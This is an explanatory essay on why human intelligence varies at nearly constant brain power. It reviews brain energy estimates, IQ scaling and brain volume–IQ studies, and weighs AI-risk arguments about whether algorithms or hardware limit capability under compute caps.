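# Differences in human intelligence at nearly constant brain energy use

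## Brain power, intelligence scores and what a correlation shows

An adult human brain uses about 20 watts (W) of power, roughly as much as a small light bulb. This is true of both a research mathematician and someone who cannot follow the first page of her proofs. Measurements of their brains' power use would not match exactly, but someone who saw only the measurements would have little idea which person was the mathematician.

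Some writers on AI infer from cases like this one that organization and algorithms (the procedures by which a system learns or reasons) determine a system's capability, not the amount of power it uses. If they are right, a legal limit on the chips an AI developer may use might not hold back dangerous systems for long, because a better-organized system could do more on the same hardware.

The inference sets a number of watts beside a score on a test, and these are very different kinds of number.

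### Where the 20 watts come from

Nobody can attach a power meter to a living brain, so physiologists measure how much oxygen it takes from the blood and convert that into energy. BioNumbers' *Average rate of oxygen consumption of the brain*, an entry in a database of biological measurements, quotes the physiologist Louis Sokoloff for the usual values: 3.5 millilitres (ml) of oxygen per 100 grams of brain per minute, and an average brain of 1,400 grams. Each millilitre of oxygen releases about 20 joules. The sum is short:

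- 3.5 ml per 100 g × 1,400 g = 49 ml of oxygen per minute
- 49 ml × 20 joules = 980 joules per minute
- 980 joules ÷ 60 seconds ≈ 16 W

The factor of 20 joules per millilitre of oxygen comes from the chemistry of glucose, which meets almost all of the brain's energy needs. Burning one mole of glucose releases about 2.8 million joules and uses six moles of oxygen, or about 134 litres. That is a little under 21 joules per millilitre, and this more exact factor gives a brain power of 17 W.

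Estimating the brain's power from its glucose uptake gives a higher figure than estimating it from oxygen use. Sokoloff's figures, in BioNumbers' *Relationship between oxygen and glucose metabolism in normal young adult human brain*, put glucose uptake at 31 micromoles per 100 grams per minute. A 1,400-gram brain would run at 20 W if it fully oxidized all of that glucose. But about 10% is not fully oxidized, according to Blazey, Snyder and colleagues (2018) in *Quantitative positron emission tomography reveals regional differences in aerobic glycolysis*, and the share is closer to a sixth when calculated from Sokoloff's figures. The oxygen figure is therefore the better guide to the energy the brain releases.

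The most common way to arrive at 20 W is cruder. *Power of a Human Brain*, a web page that collects published figures, takes 20% of a typical adult's 100 W. But the 20% is the brain's share of what the body uses at rest, and *Synapses*, a review of the brain's energy demands, puts a resting 70-kilogram adult's oxygen use at 250 ml per minute. That is about 83 W for the whole body, and a fifth of that is again 16 or 17 W. The 20 W figure seems to come partly from using a round 100 W for the body.

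Other published estimates are both higher and lower. The Scottish Intensive Care Society's *The Brain as a Metabolically Demanding Organ* gives 3 to 3.5 ml of oxygen per 100 grams per minute, or 14 to 16 W. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives 400 kilocalories a day, or just over 19 W. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* uses 12 W. Popular writing also repeats a figure of 10 W, which National Geographic's *You're a Dim Bulb* traced to the poet Paul Valéry. "About 20 W" is fair as a round number, though 16 or 17 W is probably closer. The choice hardly matters when comparing two people, since the same conversion applies to both brains.

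Hard thinking also raises the brain's energy use only slightly. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues reviewed brain-scanning studies in *The metabolic costs of cognition* (2025) and concluded that goal-directed mental work uses only about 5% more energy than the brain's resting activity. For a brain that runs on 16 to 20 W, that is at most about 1 W. The estimate is indirect because the scans track glucose use and blood flow, not the brain's energy supply itself, as Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) explains.

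### What an IQ score measures

The first IQ scores were quotients. In 1912, the psychologist William Stern proposed dividing a child's mental age (the age at which the average child does equally well) by the child's actual age. Lewis Terman multiplied the result by 100 in his Stanford-Binet scale of 1916, so an eight-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old scored 125.

Modern intelligence scores are still called quotients, though they no longer come from a division. *Binet's Error*, a paper on intelligence measurement, describes how test makers assemble questions of graded difficulty, judging how hard each question is by how many people get it right. They then give the whole test to a large sample and work out what share of people in the same age group each total beats. They convert that share to a score on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD) of 15. The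 SD is the usual spread around the mean. On a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the middle, here between 85 and 115. Someone who beats 84% of people of the same age scores 115, and someone who beats about 98% scores 130.

The standard deviation (SD) of 15 is a convention. *Agreement between clinicians' and care givers' assessment of intelligence in Nigerian children* notes that some tests have used 16 or 24. On a scale with an SD of 24, the person with a score of 130 would have 148 for the same performance.

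An IQ score gives a person's rank. A score of 140 puts a person in roughly the top 1 in 260, and a score of 70 in the bottom 1 in 44. The scores don't measure how much reasoning either person can do, so 140 doesn't represent twice the reasoning ability of 70. In *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, Haier (2014) criticized studies of mental training for missing this, noting that IQ, unlike inches or grams, has no zero that means a complete absence of what is being measured. If everyone could suddenly solve twice as many problems, and testers reset the scale using a new sample, the average score would still be 100.

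Equal gaps in IQ points may not be equal gaps in ability. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 130 to 145 are the same size in SDs because the scoring fits results to a bell curve. "IQ points per watt" is therefore a meaningless ratio. A test can show that the mathematician ranks above her baffled reader, but not that she gets three times as much thought out of each watt.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* starts by describing the typical pattern in humans. A full IQ test has 11 to 17 parts, covering abilities such as memory, arithmetic and spatial reasoning, and scores on all of them correlate positively. A statistician can use these correlations to find the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. This sum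 accounts for about half of the variation, and psychologists call it general intelligence, or *g*. The other half reflects narrower abilities and measurement error, so two people with the same *g* may still differ widely in mathematics.

*g* depends little on which tests are used to calculate it. When a large sample takes two different sets of varied tests, the two resulting *g* factors correlate highly, according to the review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*. The review also notes that the cause of the shared variation is still unknown. Charles Spearman, who first described the pattern, thought *g* reflected a kind of mental energy. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* lists that proposal beside later ones, such as mental speed, and reports that the debate is still lively. Spearman wrote before anyone could scan a living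 brain, and statisticians calculate *g* without measuring energy.

### Correlation and shared variance

A correlation, written *r*, is a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures go together across a group. At 1 every person falls on a single rising line, at -1 every person falls on a single falling line, and at 0 a straight line through the data is no help in predicting one measure from the other. The square of *r* is the share of variance (the square of the SD) that the two measures have in common.

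Large studies report a correlation near *r* = 0.25 between brain volume and IQ. At that value, the two measures share about 6% of their variance (0.25² = 0.0625). A person one SD above average in brain volume has an expected IQ of about 104. People with exactly the same brain volume would still differ in IQ, with an SD of about 14.5 points, compared with 15 for everyone. The larger-brained of two randomly chosen people would have the higher score about 58% of the time.

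The 6% describes differences within a group, not a portion of any one person's intelligence. It does not show whether either measure causes the other.

It also depends on the group. Everyone in an examination hall breathes air that is 21% oxygen, so oxygen has no correlation with marks in that hall, and yet without oxygen there would be no marks. The algebra of a simple case makes the same point. Suppose ability rises by *b* units for each unit of some cause, and other influences add a spread of *s*. If the cause itself has a spread of *c*, then

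*r* = *bc* / √(*b*²*c*² + *s*²)

If *bc* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.87, then *r* is 0.5. In a group where the cause varies half as much, the effect of each unit, *b*, is unchanged, but *r* drops to about 0.28 and the shared variance falls from 25% to 8%.

This problem affects brain research because volunteers are seldom representative of the population. *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory* used four groups of participants, three of which scored above average, and notes that this may have affected its results. A narrow spread of scores weakens a correlation, though a high average alone does not. One of those groups had a mean IQ of 115 and an SD of 13, and in a group that narrow a true correlation of 0.25 would shrink slightly, to about 0.22. The loss could be much larger in samples drawn only from selective universities.

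If healthy adults' brains all use nearly the same amount of power, the correlation between power and IQ could be close to zero even if power mattered a great deal to intelligence. Because the range is narrow, differences in power are unlikely to explain much of the gap in ability between the mathematician and her reader, unless ability is extraordinarily sensitive to small changes in power. We can't infer from this range how well a brain running on 5 W or 100 W would perform.

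### Energy, tissue, organization and learning

"Brain power" has several everyday meanings, but here it means only the rate at which the brain uses energy, in watts. This rate can change while other properties of the brain stay the same. Under anaesthesia, the brain's energy use drops sharply, as *Synapses* notes, but the patient loses no tissue and wakes up with the same knowledge.

The amount of brain tissue is harder to separate from energy use. At the same rate per gram, a brain 10% heavier uses 10% more power, so a study that finds an effect of one may be detecting an effect of the other. Tissue and ability are easier to separate, at least across species. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* points out that a cow's brain is well over 100 times the size of a mouse's, yet the cow is no smarter. Mass is also a poor measure of how many neurons a brain has. A human brain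 holds 86 billion neurons in 1.4 kilograms, while a rodent with the usual rodent proportions would need a 45-kilogram brain to hold as many.

Organization is how a brain of a given size is wired. The same article describes work by Emiliano Santarnecchi of Harvard Medical School, who used brain scans to estimate how many intermediate areas a signal passes through between regions. People with shorter paths tended to have higher IQs. This correlation has all the limits just described, but it concerns a property that can't be measured from a brain's weight or power use.

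People also differ in what they have learned. After a year of algebra, a student can solve problems she couldn't solve before, though her brain weighs nearly the same and uses nearly the same power. Learning changes the brain's connections, so in a broad sense it is part of the brain's organization. It is still useful to distinguish learning from the wiring that makes a subject easy to learn. A mathematician may be better at math than other people because of such wiring, twenty years of practice or, most likely, a mixture of the two, and a single test score can't show how much each contributed.

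Compute is the amount of calculation a computer system performs. AI developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures a total, as joules do, and FLOP per second measures a rate, as watts do.

Comparisons between brains and computers tend to start from the gap in watts, and people draw opposite lessons from it. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* compares the brain's 12 W with the 21 million watts used by Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when the paper appeared, and argues that such energy demands make an artificial superintelligence highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. *Making BREAD*, a paper on borrowing design principles from biology, treats the 20 W brain as proof that intelligent systems can run on very little power. The brain does prove that some arrangement of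 matter can reason at a human level on 20 W, but not that engineers can find a comparable arrangement in silicon. Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, writes that it remains unclear why the brain works so efficiently.

The Frontier supercomputer performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 80 billion FLOP per joule. There is no agreed equivalent for a brain, and *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* warns that assigning one is difficult at best and may be a mismeasurement. Two brains that use the same power may therefore perform different amounts of computation.

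## The view that organization and learning, not power, explain ability gaps

Writers who hold this view seldom set it out formally. Put together from their essays, the argument has five steps:

1. Healthy adults' brains all run on nearly the same power.
2. Adults differ greatly in what they can work out.
3. Brain size accounts for only a small part of those differences.
4. The rest must therefore come from how brains are organized, including what they have learned.
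5. So ability can rise a great deal on hardware that stays the same.

Someone could check steps 1 to 3 with a scanner and a test, but steps 4 and 5 are inferences, and most of the argument's problems are in those two steps.

Max H., who writes about AI risk, argued in 2023 that all modern humans run on "nearly the same hardware" and have had nearly identical amounts of training data, counting both the evolutionary history of the species and one lifetime of experience. People still differ widely in ability. Max H. concludes that small changes to a mind's structure, algorithms or curriculum could bring large gains without added hardware, and therefore wants very low limits on computing power.

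The claim that only a small difference is needed is weak, because the human case shows that the difference in hardware is small but not that the difference in organization is. Two brains of the same weight and power may still be wired very differently, since each has something like 100 trillion connections. Equal amounts of experience can also differ greatly in content. Two people may both have been awake for 16 hours a day for thirty years, but only one of them studied topology. Max H. allows for this by including curriculum, but if twenty years of study produced much of the gap between the mathematician and her reader, the gap didn't come from a small tweak.

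### The argument from human evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks whether a self-improving AI would keep gaining ability or run out of improvements. Part of the answer depends on how much ability a bigger brain adds, so he looks for evidence in the fossil record.

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky thinks we can learn very little from this, because most of the difference between the two species is "almost certainly algorithmic". He reasons that evolution can change the size of an organ quickly under strong selection pressure. If a fourfold enlargement had been enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an early human relative with an ape-sized brain, into a modern human, the change would probably have taken much less time.

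Yudkowsky makes a second argument, about energy, in *New report*, the post announcing the paper. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking brought an animal little benefit, its descendants would do best to keep the saving, and brains would shrink. But hominid brains grew, so he infers that better algorithms made each addition to the brain more worth the energy it used. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, in which efficient light bulbs can lead people to buy so much more light that they spend more on it overall. He therefore treats brain growth as a sign of better wiring, not as a measure of how much intelligence extra size brings.

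But the same reasoning implies that larger brains were an advantage. Yudkowsky accepts this, and writes that they brought significant cognitive returns during hominid evolution. He also describes human brains as looking like "scaled-up chimpanzee brains", with a larger prefrontal cortex and presumably many small adjustments, but hardly any change in gross anatomy. His explanation is that evolution builds complex machinery slowly. A gene that helps only when another gene is present cannot spread through selection until the other becomes common, and a few hundred thousand generations leave little time for many such steps. That may well be right, but the anatomy gives little reason to reject the view that size made the difference.

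The claim that better algorithms explain most of the rise in human intelligence depends largely on how fast larger brains could have evolved, which nobody has measured. Yudkowsky notes that large heads make childbirth difficult, but he doubts that human heads are close to the limit this sets, since some people have larger heads than others and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. If childbirth or the energy a large brain needs did slow the evolution of larger brains, the time it took to get from *Australopithecus* to modern humans is weaker evidence about algorithms.

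It is safer to conclude, as he does, that human intelligence did not take a hundredfold increase in brain size, whatever mixture of size and algorithms produced it. This counts against any theory that every modest gain in ability requires several times as much hardware.

Comparing species also makes it hard to separate individual ability from what groups achieve. Humans have been to the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, but humans are also far more numerous and pass on what they learn through speech and writing. Yudkowsky warns against crediting the whole difference to the individual brain. Comparing people with each other avoids most of this problem, since nearly everyone has language and many have access to the same books.

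Yudkowsky's example is the mathematician John von Neumann, whom he calls widely reputed to be the smartest person who ever lived. Yudkowsky puts the correlation between brain size and IQ at about 0.3, slightly above the figure from large studies, and adds that good nutrition or resistance to parasites in childhood could raise both. Von Neumann's brain did not seem to be even twice the average size, yet his scientific output was well over twice the average. Yudkowsky infers that something other than size can greatly increase scientific productivity. His only evidence about the size of von Neumann's brain is that it wasn't visibly much larger than other people's, but Yudkowsky hardly needs more, because an ordinary skull has no room for a brain several times the average size.

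### Einstein's training

*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* (Towards Keeperhood, 2024), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, applies the argument to learning. Albert Einstein's brain had not been trained on three times the compute of an ordinary physics professor's, yet in 1905 he proposed that light comes in quanta, explained Brownian motion, introduced special relativity and derived *E* = *mc*² while working full-time in the Swiss patent office.

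If anything, the comparison is too generous to the professors. An AI system's training compute is the total calculation used in its learning, and the nearest equivalent for a brain is its calculation per second multiplied by its years of use. Einstein turned 26 in 1905, so a 52-year-old professor with a similar brain would have had twice his training.

Towards Keeperhood attributes Einstein's advantage to what AI developers call hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training starts, such as how far each example changes the system. In a brain, these would be inborn features of how it grows and learns. The post compares a person whose settings are 5.4 standard deviations above average with one at 6.4. This difference seems smaller to the author than doubling a model's training compute, yet doubling compute might not turn a model at the level of a great physics professor into an Einstein.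 The post suggests that either a cascade of learning begins near genius level, or brains improve faster with such changes than transformers (the design behind most language models) currently do.

The numbers are illustrations, since nobody has measured these settings. On a bell curve, 5.4 SDs above the mean is about 1 person in 30 million, and 6.4 is about 1 in 13 billion. Like IQ scores, these figures are ranks, so the one-SD gap doesn't measure how different the two brains are or how hard it would be to turn one into the other.

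A footnote to *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* offers a rival explanation. Perhaps the basic human design is at least as capable as Einstein's brain, and evolution added restraints that keep very clever people interested in having children. Einstein would then have had unusually few of these restraints. The author considers this plausible, but finds it surprising that Einstein and von Neumann were so far ahead of other people who also had few restraints.

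A commenter on the post suggested that evolution had no reason to make people good at abstract physics, so a small adjustment might produce a large improvement in the few people who have it. On this view, AI developers may have little left to gain this way, because they already adjust their models for abstract reasoning.

Under both suggestions, organization still explains why Einstein was better at physics than his colleagues, but better organization might not help other systems as much. If Einstein's advantage came from removing a handicap, there is no reason to expect the same improvement in a system without that handicap.

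### What is left over after size

The weak correlation between brain size and IQ doesn't show that organization explains the rest of the variation. Brain volume and IQ share about 6% of their variance. The other 94% includes the effects of organization, but also measurement error, illness, poor sleep and how hard people tried on the day, and the correlation can't show how much each contributes. The inference becomes much stronger if someone finds particular features of wiring or learning that predict ability, and schooling is an obvious place to look.

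The 6% also needs careful interpretation, because an important cause can explain little of the variance between individuals. In the first Whitehall study of British civil servants, for example, age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the variance between individuals in deaths from lung cancer, even though 95% of those deaths were among smokers (Marmot, 2001, *Economic and social determinants of disease*).

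Both can be true. Suppose half of a group smokes, and lung cancer kills 5% of the smokers and 0.25% of the others. Smoking multiplies the risk by 20, and about 95% of the deaths are among smokers. But smoking accounts for only about 2% of the variance in who dies of lung cancer, because most smokers, like most non-smokers, don't.

The parallel between lung cancer and brain size is loose. Death from lung cancer is a rare yes-or-no event, which lowers the shared variance, while IQ varies smoothly. Expected IQ also rises only slightly with brain volume within the normal range, which supports step 3 as a claim about people. It is much weaker evidence about a brain three times as large or a third of the size.

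### A factor that hardly varies

The problem is more serious for power, which hardly varies among healthy adults. Like the oxygen in the examination hall, power could be essential to intelligence and still have no visible effect when we compare people.

Epidemiologists know this problem. Rose (1985), in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*, pointed out that if everyone in a population is equally exposed to a necessary cause of a disease, comparing the sick with the healthy won't reveal that cause, only which people are more susceptible. Marmot writes that if everyone in a population had smoked the same amount, researchers would have to look at another population that smoked less to identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer.

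The same thing happens with brains. Suppose a person's output *A*, counted in hard problems solved per month, depends on brain power *P* and on organization *g*:

*A* = *gP*ᵏ

The exponent *k* sets how strongly output depends on power. If *k* is 0, power makes no difference, and if *k* is 1, halving the power halves the output. If the mathematician and her reader both run on 20 W and her *g* is ten times his, she solves ten times as many problems as he does, whatever *k* is. We therefore can't learn the value of *k* by comparing people at 20 W, however many we include, and would have to change the power to measure it.

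*Effects of hypoglycaemia on working memory and regional cerebral blood flow* reports a trial that restricted the brain's fuel in 26 people with type 1 diabetes. On one visit, the researchers held each participant's blood glucose at a normal level, and on another they held it at about half that level for roughly 55 minutes. The order was random, and participants weren't told which visit was which. With less glucose, they did worse on a test of working memory and took about 7% longer to respond. The researchers measured blood flow during the test, so the trial doesn't show how many watts the brains lost. It does show that restricting the brain's fuel can worsen a person's performance without any change in their education.

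Larger cuts to the brain's energy supply have more severe effects. *Between life and death*, a paper on oxygen loss in the brain, describes an unethical experiment in which researchers stopped all blood flow to the brains of prisoners and patients with schizophrenia. Within five to seven seconds their eyes stopped moving and their field of vision narrowed, and about a second later their heads dropped onto their chests. For people with brain injuries, *Global glucose metabolism rate as diagnostic marker for disorder of consciousness* puts the minimum for regaining consciousness at 41% of the cortex's normal metabolism. That figure is harder to interpret because the injury itself lowers metabolism, and a patient may be unconscious from the damage rather than from a shortage of energy.

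All of this evidence concerns brains with less than their usual supply. It shows that power matters, but not whether a healthy brain would think any better with 40 W. If healthy adults' brains really do use nearly the same power, differences in power still don't explain most of the differences in ability among them.

### What a defender can reply

The view loses little if its defenders concede that power matters. Their argument is about what can happen while hardware stays fixed, so it requires only that organization can vary widely. If output is proportional to power in the formula above, cutting hardware to a tenth cuts output to a tenth, and a tenfold improvement in organization then restores it. A cap on hardware would do real good, but only until organization improved enough to offset it.

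The defender can also use Rose's point to support this view. Where everyone has the same exposure, any remaining differences must come from something else. A compute cap would make hardware nearly constant across AI developers, so the remaining differences between them would come largely from algorithms and data.

I would put more weight on this reply than on any of the earlier versions, but it leaves two gaps.

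 Human variation reaches only as far as the best human, and nobody knows how to produce a von Neumann on purpose.

Yudkowsky argues that humans are probably nowhere near the limit, and that evolution, which produced them, is a poor design process. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, though their brains have vastly more processing capacity than a pocket calculator. Evolution works by trial and error. A mutation that raises its carriers' fitness by a fraction *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a population of *N* individuals, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread. For a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000, that is a 6% chance and about 875 generations. Engineers can plan ahead and try designs that have no useful halfway stage, such as the wheel, which evolution has almost never produced. Yudkowsky therefore expects each improvement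 to be easier for engineers than it was for evolution, though he grants that evolution has a very long head start.

This makes further progress on fixed hardware likely, but it can't be used to estimate the rate. It also applies less well to smaller hardware. Yudkowsky himself points out that better algorithms and more hardware each raise the value of the other. He writes that if our ancestors had been limited to spider-sized brains, each improvement in their algorithms would have brought a smaller benefit, and many might never have evolved. People differ enormously at 20 W, but at a hundredth of a watt they might not differ as much, and there might be no clever people.

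## The view that more brain tissue gives more ability

Yudkowsky's remark about spider-sized brains partly supports the main rival view, that the amount of tissue determines much of what a brain can do. More tissue usually means more neurons and connections, and so more capacity to hold and combine information. If so, people with larger brains should do somewhat better on average.

### Neurons in humans and other primates

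Because brain mass is a poor guide to ability across species, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted neurons instead. She dissolves brain tissue into an even suspension, stains the cell nuclei and counts them in small samples. About 16 billion of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that carries out much of our reasoning. She estimates that gorillas and orangutans have around 8 or 9 billion cortical neurons, and chimpanzees 6 or 7 billion. An African elephant has a heavier brain than a human and about three times as many neurons, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement, and fewer than 6 billion are in the cortex.

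By this count, humans have nearly twice as many cortical neurons as any other primate. The human brain also has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, so evolution seems to have enlarged the brain without changing the basic ratio of neurons to tissue.

This is good evidence that quantity matters, but it can't show how much, because humans also differ from gorillas in wiring, length of childhood and language. Comparing people with each other removes most of those differences, but the range of brain sizes is much narrower.

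### The correlation between brain volume and IQ

Researchers have suspected since the 19th century that people with larger brains are more intelligent. For most of that time they had to measure heads from the outside, and some had to judge intelligence from school results. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) later let them measure the volume of a living brain. The first MRI study, from 1991, found a correlation between brain volume and IQ of 0.51 in 20 men and 0.33 in 20 women, according to *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022). A correlation of 0.51 would mean that brain size and IQ share a quarter of their variance, but with only 20 men, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.09 to 0.78.

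A meta-analysis reduces this problem by pooling many studies and giving the more precise ones more weight. McDaniel's 2005 meta-analysis covered 37 samples with 1,530 healthy people. *Brain volume and intelligence* (Gignac and Bates, 2017) reports that its average correlation between brain volume and IQ was 0.29, or 0.33 after correcting for samples whose IQ scores varied too little.

The estimate then fell to 0.24 in *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (2015), in which Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues pooled 88 studies with over 8,000 people, including patients with various illnesses. They also asked other researchers for unpublished results. Published correlations averaged 0.30 and unpublished ones 0.17, so researchers seem to have often left small correlations out of their papers. The headline of Neuroscience News' article on this result,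 *Bigger Brains Don’t Mean Higher IQ*, goes too far, because people with larger brains did score higher on average.

Gignac and Bates thought 0.24 was too low. Illness can depress a patient's test score, and it does so more in some patients than in others, which blurs any link with brain size. They therefore took only the healthy adults from the same data, 32 samples with 2,305 people, and found an average of 0.27. They also corrected for range restriction, the loss that a narrow spread of scores causes. If *u* is the population's SD divided by the sample's, the corrected correlation is

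*r*ᶜ = *ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

For a sample with an IQ SD of 12, *u* is 15/12, or 1.25, and an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.31. Across all 32 samples, the correction raised the average correlation to 0.30.

Gignac and Bates also argued that less thorough IQ testing had lowered the correlations. A short test ranks people less accurately than a long one, and random error in either measure weakens a correlation. They graded each study by the number of tests, the kinds of ability covered and the testing time. An excellent assessment had nine or more tests, covered at least three kinds of ability and lasted 40 minutes or more. A single reasoning test, such as Raven's matrices, was rated only fair. The corrected correlations were 0.21 for fair assessments, 0.32 for good ones and 0.39 for excellent ones, and Gignac and Bates concluded that the best estimate was about 0.40. But the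 excellent assessments came from 13 samples totaling only 565 people, and small studies are the most likely to have been published because their results were striking.

*Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2018) guarded against selective reporting by registering its analysis in advance. It used data from 13,608 adults over 40 in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and adjusted for sex, age, height and 40 measures of genetic ancestry. Ancestry matters because families from different regions may differ slightly both in brain size and in the schools and health care they had. The correlation between brain volume and reasoning was 0.19, and it was the same after adjusting for place of birth and neighbourhood deprivation instead of ancestry.

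The Biobank test had 13 questions and a two-minute limit, which made it poor by Gignac and Bates's standards. When people took it again, their two scores correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the test's reliability estimates what the correlation would be without random error in the test. Using the lower reliability, 0.19 / √0.60 is about 0.25. Much of the gap between 0.19 and earlier estimates could therefore come from the test.

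The largest meta-analysis, published by Pietschnig and colleagues in 2022, pooled 194 samples with 26,764 people. In healthy people the correlation between brain volume and intelligence was 0.24, or 0.29 after correcting for range restriction. The team also tested how much the result depended on choices about which researchers reasonably differ, such as whether to include children, which tests to accept and how to weight each sample. Across 432 combinations of these choices, the correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three-quarters of the results were no higher than 0.26. Gignac and Bates's choices, applied to the larger set of studies, gave 0.34 rather than 0.40.

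Test quality does seem to matter, but its effect is hard to separate from that of sample size. In the 2022 data, excellent assessments gave an uncorrected correlation of 0.31 and good ones 0.19. But the samples with excellent assessments averaged 66 people, and those with good ones about 380, because few large studies can test each person for an hour. After the analysis adjusted for year of publication and whether a result was published, excellent assessments raised the correlation by only about 0.06. Fair assessments also broke the expected order, with a correlation of 0.33, higher than either, though from only seven samples.

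Correlations in healthy samples also fell by about 0.05 per decade, which is common when a field moves from small studies to larger ones. Correlations still differ between the largest samples in the 2022 data. In one sample with a mean age of 63, who took four tests, the correlation was 0.21 for 3,900 men and 0.26 for 4,192 women. In 1,319 adults with a mean age of about 21, it was 0.07.

For healthy people taking a decent test, a value between 0.2 and 0.3 fits most of this evidence. The 0.25 used earlier is a reasonable middle figure, and 0.40 looks too high.

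### Does a larger brain cause higher ability?

Brain size and intelligence could be correlated without size having any effect if, as Yudkowsky noted, good childhood nutrition raises both. Intelligence could also affect brain size, since brains change with use. Nave and colleagues say that their data can't exclude either possibility.

One of their results makes it harder to believe that more brain tissue simply gives more ability. When they split brain volume into its parts, grey matter, which contains the neurons' cell bodies, had the strongest link with reasoning, at 0.13. The link was 0.06 for white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect distant regions, and 0.05 for cerebrospinal fluid, which does not process information. Part of the link between brain volume and reasoning may therefore reflect healthy growth of the whole head, or errors in how the software sorted fluid from tissue.

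Siblings offer a better test, because they have the same parents and usually similar food, schools and neighbourhoods. If family circumstances produced the whole correlation, the sibling with the larger brain would score no higher on average than the other. In *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019) compared siblings in larger samples than the early studies had used, and found that the link between brain size and intelligence persisted within families. The early studies seemed to find no such link, but Lee and colleagues point out that each had fewer than 100 people. A study of 50 pairs would miss a true correlation of 0.15 about four times in five.

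The correlation between brain size and IQ is probably weaker within families than between them. The largest of the older sibling studies measured head circumference in nearly 29,000 children aged four and seven, and the correlation with IQ within families was only 57% as large as the one between families. Some of this drop would be expected even if brain size does affect intelligence, because siblings resemble each other, so the true differences between them are small relative to measurement error. On the other hand, children of that age mature at different speeds, and if some are ahead in both head growth and test performance, this would create a correlation that might vanish by adulthood.

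Comparing siblings also doesn't control for anything that happened to only one of them. A difficult pregnancy or an early infection could reduce both brain growth and later ability in one child but not the other.

Genetic studies avoid this problem, because nothing that happens after conception changes the variants a person inherited. Brain size is highly heritable. The review *What Twin Studies Tell Us About the Heritability of Brain Development* cites a Dutch study of 258 twins and siblings in which genetic differences accounted for about 90% of the variance in total brain volume. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* tested whether the variants that go with larger brains also go with higher intelligence, comparing genetic data on brain volume from 47,316 people with data on intelligence from 269,867. The genetic correlation, which measures how far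 the same variants affect two traits, was 0.24. *Intelligence, educational attainment, and brain structure in those at familial high‐risk* quotes a similar figure of 0.29 for intelligence and the volume inside the skull.

Squaring 0.24 gives about 6%, so most of the genetic differences that affect intelligence are unrelated to brain volume. This counts against size being the main reason people differ in intelligence, but not against it being one cause among many.

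The pattern of the genetic overlap is more informative than its size. Lee and colleagues found that variants linked to a larger skull volume tend also to be linked to more years of education, which they used as a stand-in for intelligence, but many variants linked to education have no link to skull volume. If education or mental exercise made brains grow, variants that lead to more education should generally lead to larger brains too. We would expect this asymmetry if brain size were one of several things that raise ability.

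A related method, Mendelian randomization, treats inheritance as a natural experiment, because chance decides which of a parent's variants a child receives, much as it decides which patients in a trial get a drug or a placebo. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* found that variants for a larger head in infancy were associated with higher scores on intelligence tests. Variants for a longer or heavier baby weren't, which makes it less likely that the result just reflects general growth before birth.

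The comparison with a drug trial fails if a variant affects ability other than through brain size. This is a concern here because the genome-wide study found 92 genes shared between brain volume and intelligence, many of which help regulate cell growth. A variant that alters cell growth could easily change how neurons connect as well as how much space they take up. In that case, a larger brain would accompany higher ability without causing it.

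*Associations Between Polygenic Scores for Cognitive and Non-cognitive Factors of Educational Attainment* adds to the doubt. The study used polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants, in American adolescents. A higher score for cognitive performance was associated with a larger brain, as expected. So was a higher score for variants that help people stay in education for other reasons, though more weakly. Test performance therefore isn't the only thing that connects those variants to brain size.

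In a review of this research, Lee and Morris (2025) argue that genetic associations with intelligence must partly reflect real effects of DNA, because the associations persist when researchers compare siblings. That seems right, but it doesn't show what the genes change in the brain.

On balance, a larger brain probably increases ability. No study has added healthy tissue to a human brain and tested the person before and after, so the strength of this effect is much less certain than the correlation between brain size and ability.

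### How much ability would more tissue add?

A correlation of 0.25 between brain volume and intelligence means that volume explains little of why people differ in ability. But brain volume varies so little between people that each extra gram could still have a considerable effect.

The calculation needs the SD of brain volume as a percentage of the average. The results in Nave and colleagues imply an SD of about 146 cubic centimetres (cm³), since a rise of one SD in volume goes with 0.19 SD in reasoning and a rise of 1 cm³ goes with 0.0013 SD. Their measure includes fluid, and the average on such a measure is around 1,500 cm³. The SD is therefore close to 10% for men and women together. Among men alone or women alone it is nearer 8%. Taking 10%:

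- one SD more volume, or 10% more tissue, goes with 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 IQ points
- a doubling takes ln 2 / ln 1.1 ≈ 7.3 steps of 10% each
- 7.3 × 3.75 ≈ 27 IQ points

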